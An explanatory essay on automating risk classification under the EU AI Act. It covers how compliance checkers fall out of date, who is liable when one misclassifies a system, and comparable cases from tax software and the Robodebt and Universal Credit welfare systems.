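The answer to the last test should not change. If it does, the programmer has probably broken the Annex III rules while editing something else.

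### Getting the law in machine-readable form

The EU already publishes its laws in a form that software can retrieve. Eduverse gets the AI Act from the EU Publications Office through an API. The identifier, 02024R1689-20260727, ends with the version's date. A developer could check every night for a newer version and get a list of the paragraphs that differ.

The consolidated text, which merges the original law with its amendments, is for information only, and the Official Journal remains authoritative. It omits the amendment's recitals, including the one that extends the exemption for systems already on the market to later units. A program that reads only the consolidated articles would miss that extension.

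Even when the law is available as machine-readable text, someone has to decide what "solely used" means in paragraph 1a before encoding it as a rule. The Commission could make that work easier, without giving any code legal force, by publishing the examples in its guidelines as structured test cases, each with facts, a result and a date. Every developer could then run them after each change.

### How much work is maintenance?

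The best figures come from British Coal, the state mining company, which was helping to develop a program for deciding workers' injury claims. Each year, the developers expected:

- 10 to 20 court judgments in the company's own cases, and about 5 in other employers' cases
- up to 20 new sets of regulations
- 10 technical instructions
- 10 to 15 changes in company policy
- 30 other changes, for example in medical opinion

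This adds up to as many as 100 changes a year, or about two a week. No more than 20 of them were new regulations, so a maintainer who tracked only the legislation would have missed most of the changes.

Three developers, two of them new to legal software, built the pilot in six person-months. Bench-Capon and Coenen considered maintenance the greatest barrier to using such programs, but they didn't measure how many hours it took with or without isomorphism, and they acknowledged that one project couldn't prove their case. The French housing-benefit project's cost estimate also excluded keeping the code current. There is therefore good evidence that legal programs need constant maintenance, but very little evidence about its cost.

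For the AI Act, editing the code is probably quicker than interpreting the law. Changing two dates takes minutes, and a current language model can compare two versions of a law and draft the edits. Deciding whether paragraph 1a covers machinery could take a lawyer much longer.

### Have the compliance checkers caught up?

Tools can easily end up only partly updated. The methodology page of the EU AI Act Risk Classifier lists the July 2024 text and the later political agreement as its legal basis, not the amendment that Parliament and Council adopted. It gives the new date for Annex III uses but doesn't mention the new bans or the move of machinery. Someone who saw the new date might reasonably assume that the rest was current.

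artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes the text of the amendment, but the flowchart that the site published for its popular checker dates from 2025. An up-to-date legal text on a website doesn't prove that the questionnaire beside it follows that text. Users can test any checker, including the Commission's, by entering the robot and the undressing app from the table. A checker should also state which version of the law it applies, so that users don't have to find out this way.

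### When a changed AI system needs a new answer

The AI Act's main term for an important change is "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The change must also affect whether the system meets those requirements, or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

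This is the wrong trigger for reclassification, because it assumes that the system is already high-risk. A CV formatter that qualifies for the exemption has never had a conformity assessment. If its developer adds a "strong match" label, the formatter becomes high-risk, but a program that waits for a "substantial modification" may never ask about it. It is safer to repeat the relevant questions whenever one of the inputs to the high-risk test may have changed:

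| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New sales page aimed at recruiters | Annex III use |
| New score, label or ranking | Profiling and the exemption conditions |
| Connection to another AI system | Whether the two together influence decisions |
| Same software built into a lift | Annex I route |
| Newer language model, same function | Usually not the category, but whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements |

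Most of these changes happen in different departments, so engineers may know about the new label but not about the sales page. A company could link the classification to its release process and require marketing staff to report new target customers, much as they already send advertisements to lawyers for approval.

Customers can also change how they use a system without telling the provider, and may then take on the provider's duties. A stored classification should therefore name the use it covers, such as "exempt when used to reformat CVs" rather than just "exempt".

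### General-purpose systems and agents

A one-off classification works best for a product that does one thing. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which can both summarise a contract and assess a job applicant. Because the assistant's intended purpose depends on the provider's materials, changing the marketing can also change its category, even if the software stays the same.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, make the problem harder. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend much more on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect than on how its developers built it. For example, a company might use an accounting agent to match invoices to orders, which is not an Annex III use. If an employee then asks the agent to decide which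 private customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that is an Annex III use, even though the company hasn't installed or bought anything new.

An agent can also change its behaviour as it stores memories and adjusts to feedback. The provider then has to distinguish planned adaptation from a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

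Software could use such an inventory to trigger a new classification. If an accounting agent tried to open the personnel database for the first time, the program could block the connection until someone had answered the Annex III questions again. This check would catch new tools more reliably than new uses of old ones. An agent that may only read email and write documents can start ranking job applicants without any new tool, by reading emailed applications and writing the ranking in a document.

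## Who answers when the software picks the wrong category?

Suppose that in 2028 a small company uses a free compliance checker to classify its CV-ranking tool. Asked whether the tool makes hiring decisions, the company truthfully answers no, because recruiters make them, and the checker wrongly returns "not high-risk". By the time anyone notices the mistake, 40 employers are using the tool. Under the AI Act, the company is responsible for the mistake, and the checker's maker has no duty to get the category right.

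### From the wrong answer to a fine

What happens next depends on how the company understood the result. If it thought that its tool has an Annex III use but qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption, an authority can ask for the documented assessment that Article 6(4) requires. A printout of the checker's one-line answer would hardly be enough. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces also keeps the Article 80 procedure for correcting a wrong exemption.

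Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt the exemption must evaluate the system. If it finds the system is high-risk, it orders the company to meet the requirements and sets a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and must restrict sales or have the system withdrawn.

The company may instead have concluded that its tool has no Annex III use. Article 80 doesn't cover this more basic mistake, because it applies only to systems that a provider has classified under Article 6(3). If an authority discovered the mistake, it would probably use Article 79, the general procedure for AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. That procedure is harsher and allows at most 15 working days for corrections. Few companies could document and test a high-risk system in three weeks, so this one would probably have to stop selling its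 tool.

Article 80 leaves it unclear whether an authority can fine a company that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time. It mentions fines for companies that miss the deadline and for those that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. There would be little reason to specify these cases if every misclassification already led to a fine, which suggests that honest companies get a chance to correct the mistake. But Article 99 allows fines for breaching a provider's duties, and this company did sell a high-risk system without fulfilling them. Article 99 also requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, which implies that some unintentional breaches can be fined. No court has decided which reading is correct.

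If the company has a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine is €150,000, because small companies face the lower of the two statutory figures. That is less than the estimated first-year cost of compliance for one high-risk product. Taking the tool off the market for several months would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The rules on fines also have a gap. Article 99(4), the Act's main list of punishable breaches, covers the registration of high-risk systems but not the duties to document and register exempt ones. Member states have to set their own penalties for breaches of those duties. Under Article 75c of the amended Act, the AI Office, part of the Commission, can fine companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) doesn't list. These include many companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. Two companies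 that both failed to document an exemption could therefore face different penalties because they have different supervisors.

### Inheriting somebody else's mistake

A reseller or deployer can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 without realising it. Suppose a recruitment agency sells the CV-ranking tool under its own name. The law determines the tool's category, whatever category the original company or its checker assigned, so the agency takes on the provider's duties and is responsible for the wrong category too.

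The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it normally still has to help the new provider. Under the amended Article 25, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. Another amendment added a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for refusing to provide it.

Manufacturers can also be responsible for a supplier's classification mistakes. If a lift maker sells a high-risk safety component with its lift and under its own name, Article 25 treats the lift maker as the component's provider. The lift maker should therefore ask its supplier for the reasons behind a "not high-risk" classification, and perhaps for a promise to pay if the classification is wrong, though that promise is worth little if the supplier can't afford to pay.

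Employers that only use the CV-ranking tool remain deployers and have their own duties, such as arranging human oversight. They can easily breach these duties if they trust the provider's mistaken classification. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, but this check helps only if they already suspect the system is high-risk.

### Is trusting a checker a defence?

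The AI Act contains no defence for companies that relied on a tool, and EU competition law suggests that courts would be reluctant to create one. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies coordinated their prices after a law firm advised them that they could. The Court of Justice held that neither a lawyer's advice nor a decision by a national competition authority let a company escape a fine, so relying on a free questionnaire is unlikely to protect a company either.

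A company could still argue that it wasn't at fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court required intent or negligence for a fine. But a company meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, even if it didn't know. If the Court applied the same test to the AI Act, the seller of a CV-ranking tool would probably lose, because Annex III expressly mentions evaluating job candidates. The seller of a document search tool would have a better argument, because the tool's category is much harder to determine.

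Relying on a checker is more likely to reduce a fine than to prevent one. The factors in Article 99 include negligence, cooperation with the authority and the precautions the company took. A company would look careful if it could prove that it had answered every question fully and asked a lawyer about the doubtful ones. Tao and colleagues found that some checkers produce a downloadable report, while others only show the result on the screen. Users of checkers that don't produce a report have to save the questions and answers themselves before the maker changes the wording.

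### What the disclaimers are worth

Makers of compliance checkers generally tell users not to rely on them. Tao and colleagues found disclaimers for six of the eight questionnaires they studied. GDPRLocal's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker Tool for Fast AI Compliance* describes its results as information, not legal advice. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu, whose checker comes from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends asking a lawyer. Users had good reason to follow this advice, because in August 2026 the page still gave the maximum fine as €40 million, a figure from Parliament's negotiating position.

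Official sources are just as cautious. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* presents the checker as a way to determine whether legal obligations apply, but the European Commission's legal notice for the same site warns that the information may be incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Gids AI-verordening* (2024), a guide for companies, states that nobody can derive rights from it. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator with a key role in implementing the Act, calls its own checker "a good starting point".

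EU law sometimes holds authorities to what they have told people, under the principle of legitimate expectations. The Court of Justice requires assurances that are precise, unconditional, consistent, lawful and from an authorised source. The European Commission's checker only shows which rules "may apply", so it gives no such assurance. There would be a further obstacle to relying on a national regulator's tool, because the Court held in *Krücken* (1988) that a national authority can't create a legitimate expectation by acting contrary to EU law.

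The final guidelines on high-risk classification should carry more weight than any checker. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court held that the Commission may not simply depart from its published guidelines on setting fines. In *Expedia* (2012), it held that a Commission notice did not bind national competition authorities. National authorities have more reason to follow the AI guidelines, because Article 80 of the AI Act requires them to base their evaluation on those guidelines as well as on Article 6(3). A company whose product closely matches an official example would therefore have a strong argument against a fine, even if the Court later rejected the example. The Commission's draft of May 2026 supports this argument much less, since it is only a consultation text.

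Under EU customs law, an importer that doesn't know which tariff category its goods belong to can apply for binding tariff information, a written decision that customs authorities across the EU must respect, usually for three years. The AI Act has no equivalent for risk categories. Its closest substitute is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing AI systems. Authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith.

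### Taxpayers who blamed their software

The United States has more experience with official tools that people can't safely rely on. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined the Interactive Tax Assistant, a questionnaire on the federal tax authority's website. They found that the questionnaire makes complicated law look simple and that its answers sometimes depart from the law, in the taxpayer's favour or against it.

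A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer from the tax authority's tool gets little protection. American law cancels penalties that result from certain mistaken written advice by the authority, but a notice in the tool states that its answers don't count as such advice. Blank and Osofsky object that this favours wealthy people, who can buy a professional opinion that may protect them from penalties, while users of the free tool get no comparable protection. The same problem could arise under the AI Act if authorities accepted a law firm's memo as evidence of care but gave no weight to a saved result from the Commission's checker.

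In 2021 the tax authority adopted a fairer policy for the FAQs on its website. Taxpayers who reasonably and honestly relied on a wrong answer there still owe the tax but can avoid some penalties. National authorities could make a similar promise about an official AI Act checker. If the checker gave a wrong result, a company that had answered truthfully would have to make its system comply but wouldn't pay a fine. Applicants would lose no protection from then on, and the authority would have a good reason to keep the checker accurate.

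American courts have had little sympathy for taxpayers who blamed commercial software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court pointed out that tax software is only as good as the information people enter. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a couple had to pay the penalty despite comparing themselves to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, who had also used TurboTax when he underpaid his taxes. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused a man who had bought a more advanced version of his software to deal with an unfamiliar form and then made a single mistake copying information from the form.

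All three taxpayers got something wrong themselves, so the cases don't settle what should happen when a program misapplies the law to correct facts. The company with the CV-ranking tool falls somewhere between these two situations, because it answered truthfully but the question covered less than the law does.

### Can the company sue the tool's maker?

A company that paid for a checker could sue for breach of contract. Its chances would depend on national law and on what the maker promised. Some countries limit how far a business can exclude liability in its standard terms. German law, for example, doesn't let those terms exclude liability for gross negligence. A court might find gross negligence if the maker sold a checker in 2028 that still applied the 2024 text, but probably not if the maker had misunderstood "preparatory task".

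A company that used a free checker would more likely have to claim negligence, and many legal systems restrict such claims for purely financial loss. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank wrongly vouched for one of the agency's clients. The judges accepted that someone who gives careless advice can be liable for financial loss, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Most checkers carry a similar warning. Even without one, the company would have to prove that it would have acted differently with a better checker, and some courts won't let a business pass on a fine for its own breach.

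The new Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that apply alongside the AI Act, expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, so the company can't use it to recover purely financial losses such as fines, lost sales and the cost of a late redesign.

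Someone injured by a misclassified product would have a stronger claim, but mainly against its manufacturer. If a lift with a faulty AI component hurts a passenger, and the component doesn't meet safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury, a court must presume that the product was defective. The passenger would find it harder to sue the maker of the checker that classified the component as harmless. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper reader followed a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. That case concerned a printed newspaper under the old directive, but the new directive also excludes mere information, and a wrong risk category resembles advice.

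Software makers could choose to accept some responsibility. TurboTax's maker promises to pay penalties and interest caused by errors in the program's calculations, but not those caused by wrong entries. The maker of a compliance checker could likewise guarantee that its rules follow a stated version of the Act. Users would remain responsible for their answers, except where the checker's question was misleading.

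### When the state runs the code

If an authority used software to classify AI systems, companies would have to challenge the state's program instead of defending their own classification. Two welfare cases show how difficult such a challenge can be.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the government checked claims against annual income from tax records. Where it had no better evidence, the system spread that income evenly over the period. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the system would calculate an overpayment even if the person had reported everything correctly.

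The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that officials had made about 20,000 such checks a year before automation, and that the department expected automation to raise the number to about 783,000 in 2016–17. According to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

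In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging people's income did not fit the legislation. People who received a notice often did not know that the department had used averaging, and they had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove the debt. Some appealed and won, but the department did not challenge those rulings in a higher forum, where a published decision might have exposed the problem, and it kept using the method on everyone else.

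An appeal can therefore correct one person's result without correcting the program. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and access for independent experts to the underlying rules and algorithms. An expert with that access could have found the error once, on behalf of everyone affected.

In the English case, the program followed the regulations correctly. Universal Credit, the main British welfare payment for people of working age, depends on the wages someone receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a single mother, was normally paid on the last working day of the month. When that day fell early because of a weekend, the system counted two salaries in one period and none in another. She was allowed to earn a certain amount each period before her benefit fell, and in a period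 without wages this allowance went to waste. At 2018 rates, that cost a parent in her position about £125 each time:

```
£198 allowance × 63% reduction rate ≈ £125
```

In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal agreed with the department about what the regulations meant but ruled unanimously that the minister had acted irrationally by refusing to fix the problem for people paid monthly. The department had argued that an exception would complicate an automated system and cost money to build. Lady Justice Rose accepted that clear rules always produce some hard cases, but said this one was predictable and arbitrary and recurred every few months. The government then changed the regulations so that officials could move a salary to a different period.

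Checking the code against the regulations would have found nothing wrong in Johnson's case. Officials could see that the result made no sense, but they had no power to change it. Johnson had to go to court over a problem with dates that was easy to explain. An authority that automated AI Act classifications would need staff who can overrule the program and a way to report rules that repeatedly give absurd results.

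Companies would at least have better procedural rights than the people who received Robodebt notices. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, an authority must state the exact grounds for a decision against a company. It could hardly do this by citing a program's output. It would have to identify the facts and the legal provision, and the company could then dispute either. Except in urgent cases, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it makes the decision.

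### People who never see the result

A job applicant whom the CV-ranking tool rejects may never learn that the tool exists, let alone that a checker put it in the wrong category. Several of the applicant's rights depend on that category:

| Right | Does the system have to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| To know that a system helps decide about you (Article 26) | Yes |
| To get an explanation of its role in a harmful decision (Article 86) | Yes |
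| To complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | No |
| To ask an organisation about your personal data (data protection law) | No |

If the software wrongly labels a hiring tool as not high-risk, applicants still have the legal right to be told about the tool and to get an explanation, because the law still treats it as high-risk. In practice, an employer that trusts the label won't inform anyone, and an applicant who asks for an explanation will first have to argue that the tool is high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act.

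Anyone, including a trade union or campaign group, can complain under Article 85 without having suffered harm. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the AI Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. The company has the right to respond before the authority reclassifies its tool. Applicants have no equivalent procedure to challenge a "not high-risk" classification, and would have to rely on national law if the authority did nothing.

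Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority and, if these are not enough, ask it to organise technical tests. These powers cover only high-risk systems with an Annex III use. An equality body that suspects a misclassification may therefore have to persuade the authority that the system is high-risk before it can get the evidence to prove this.

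Data protection law is often more useful because it doesn't depend on the AI Act's categories. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A job applicant could make the same argument about a ranking that recruiters nearly always follow. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. But the applicant must first suspect that an automated system was involved and know whom to ask.

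Someone who suspects discrimination can also sue the employer. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant wanted to know whom the company had hired instead. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could take the employer's refusal into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

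The provider's employees may be best placed to reveal a misclassification. They know what the tool does and may have seen how a colleague answered the checker's questions. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.
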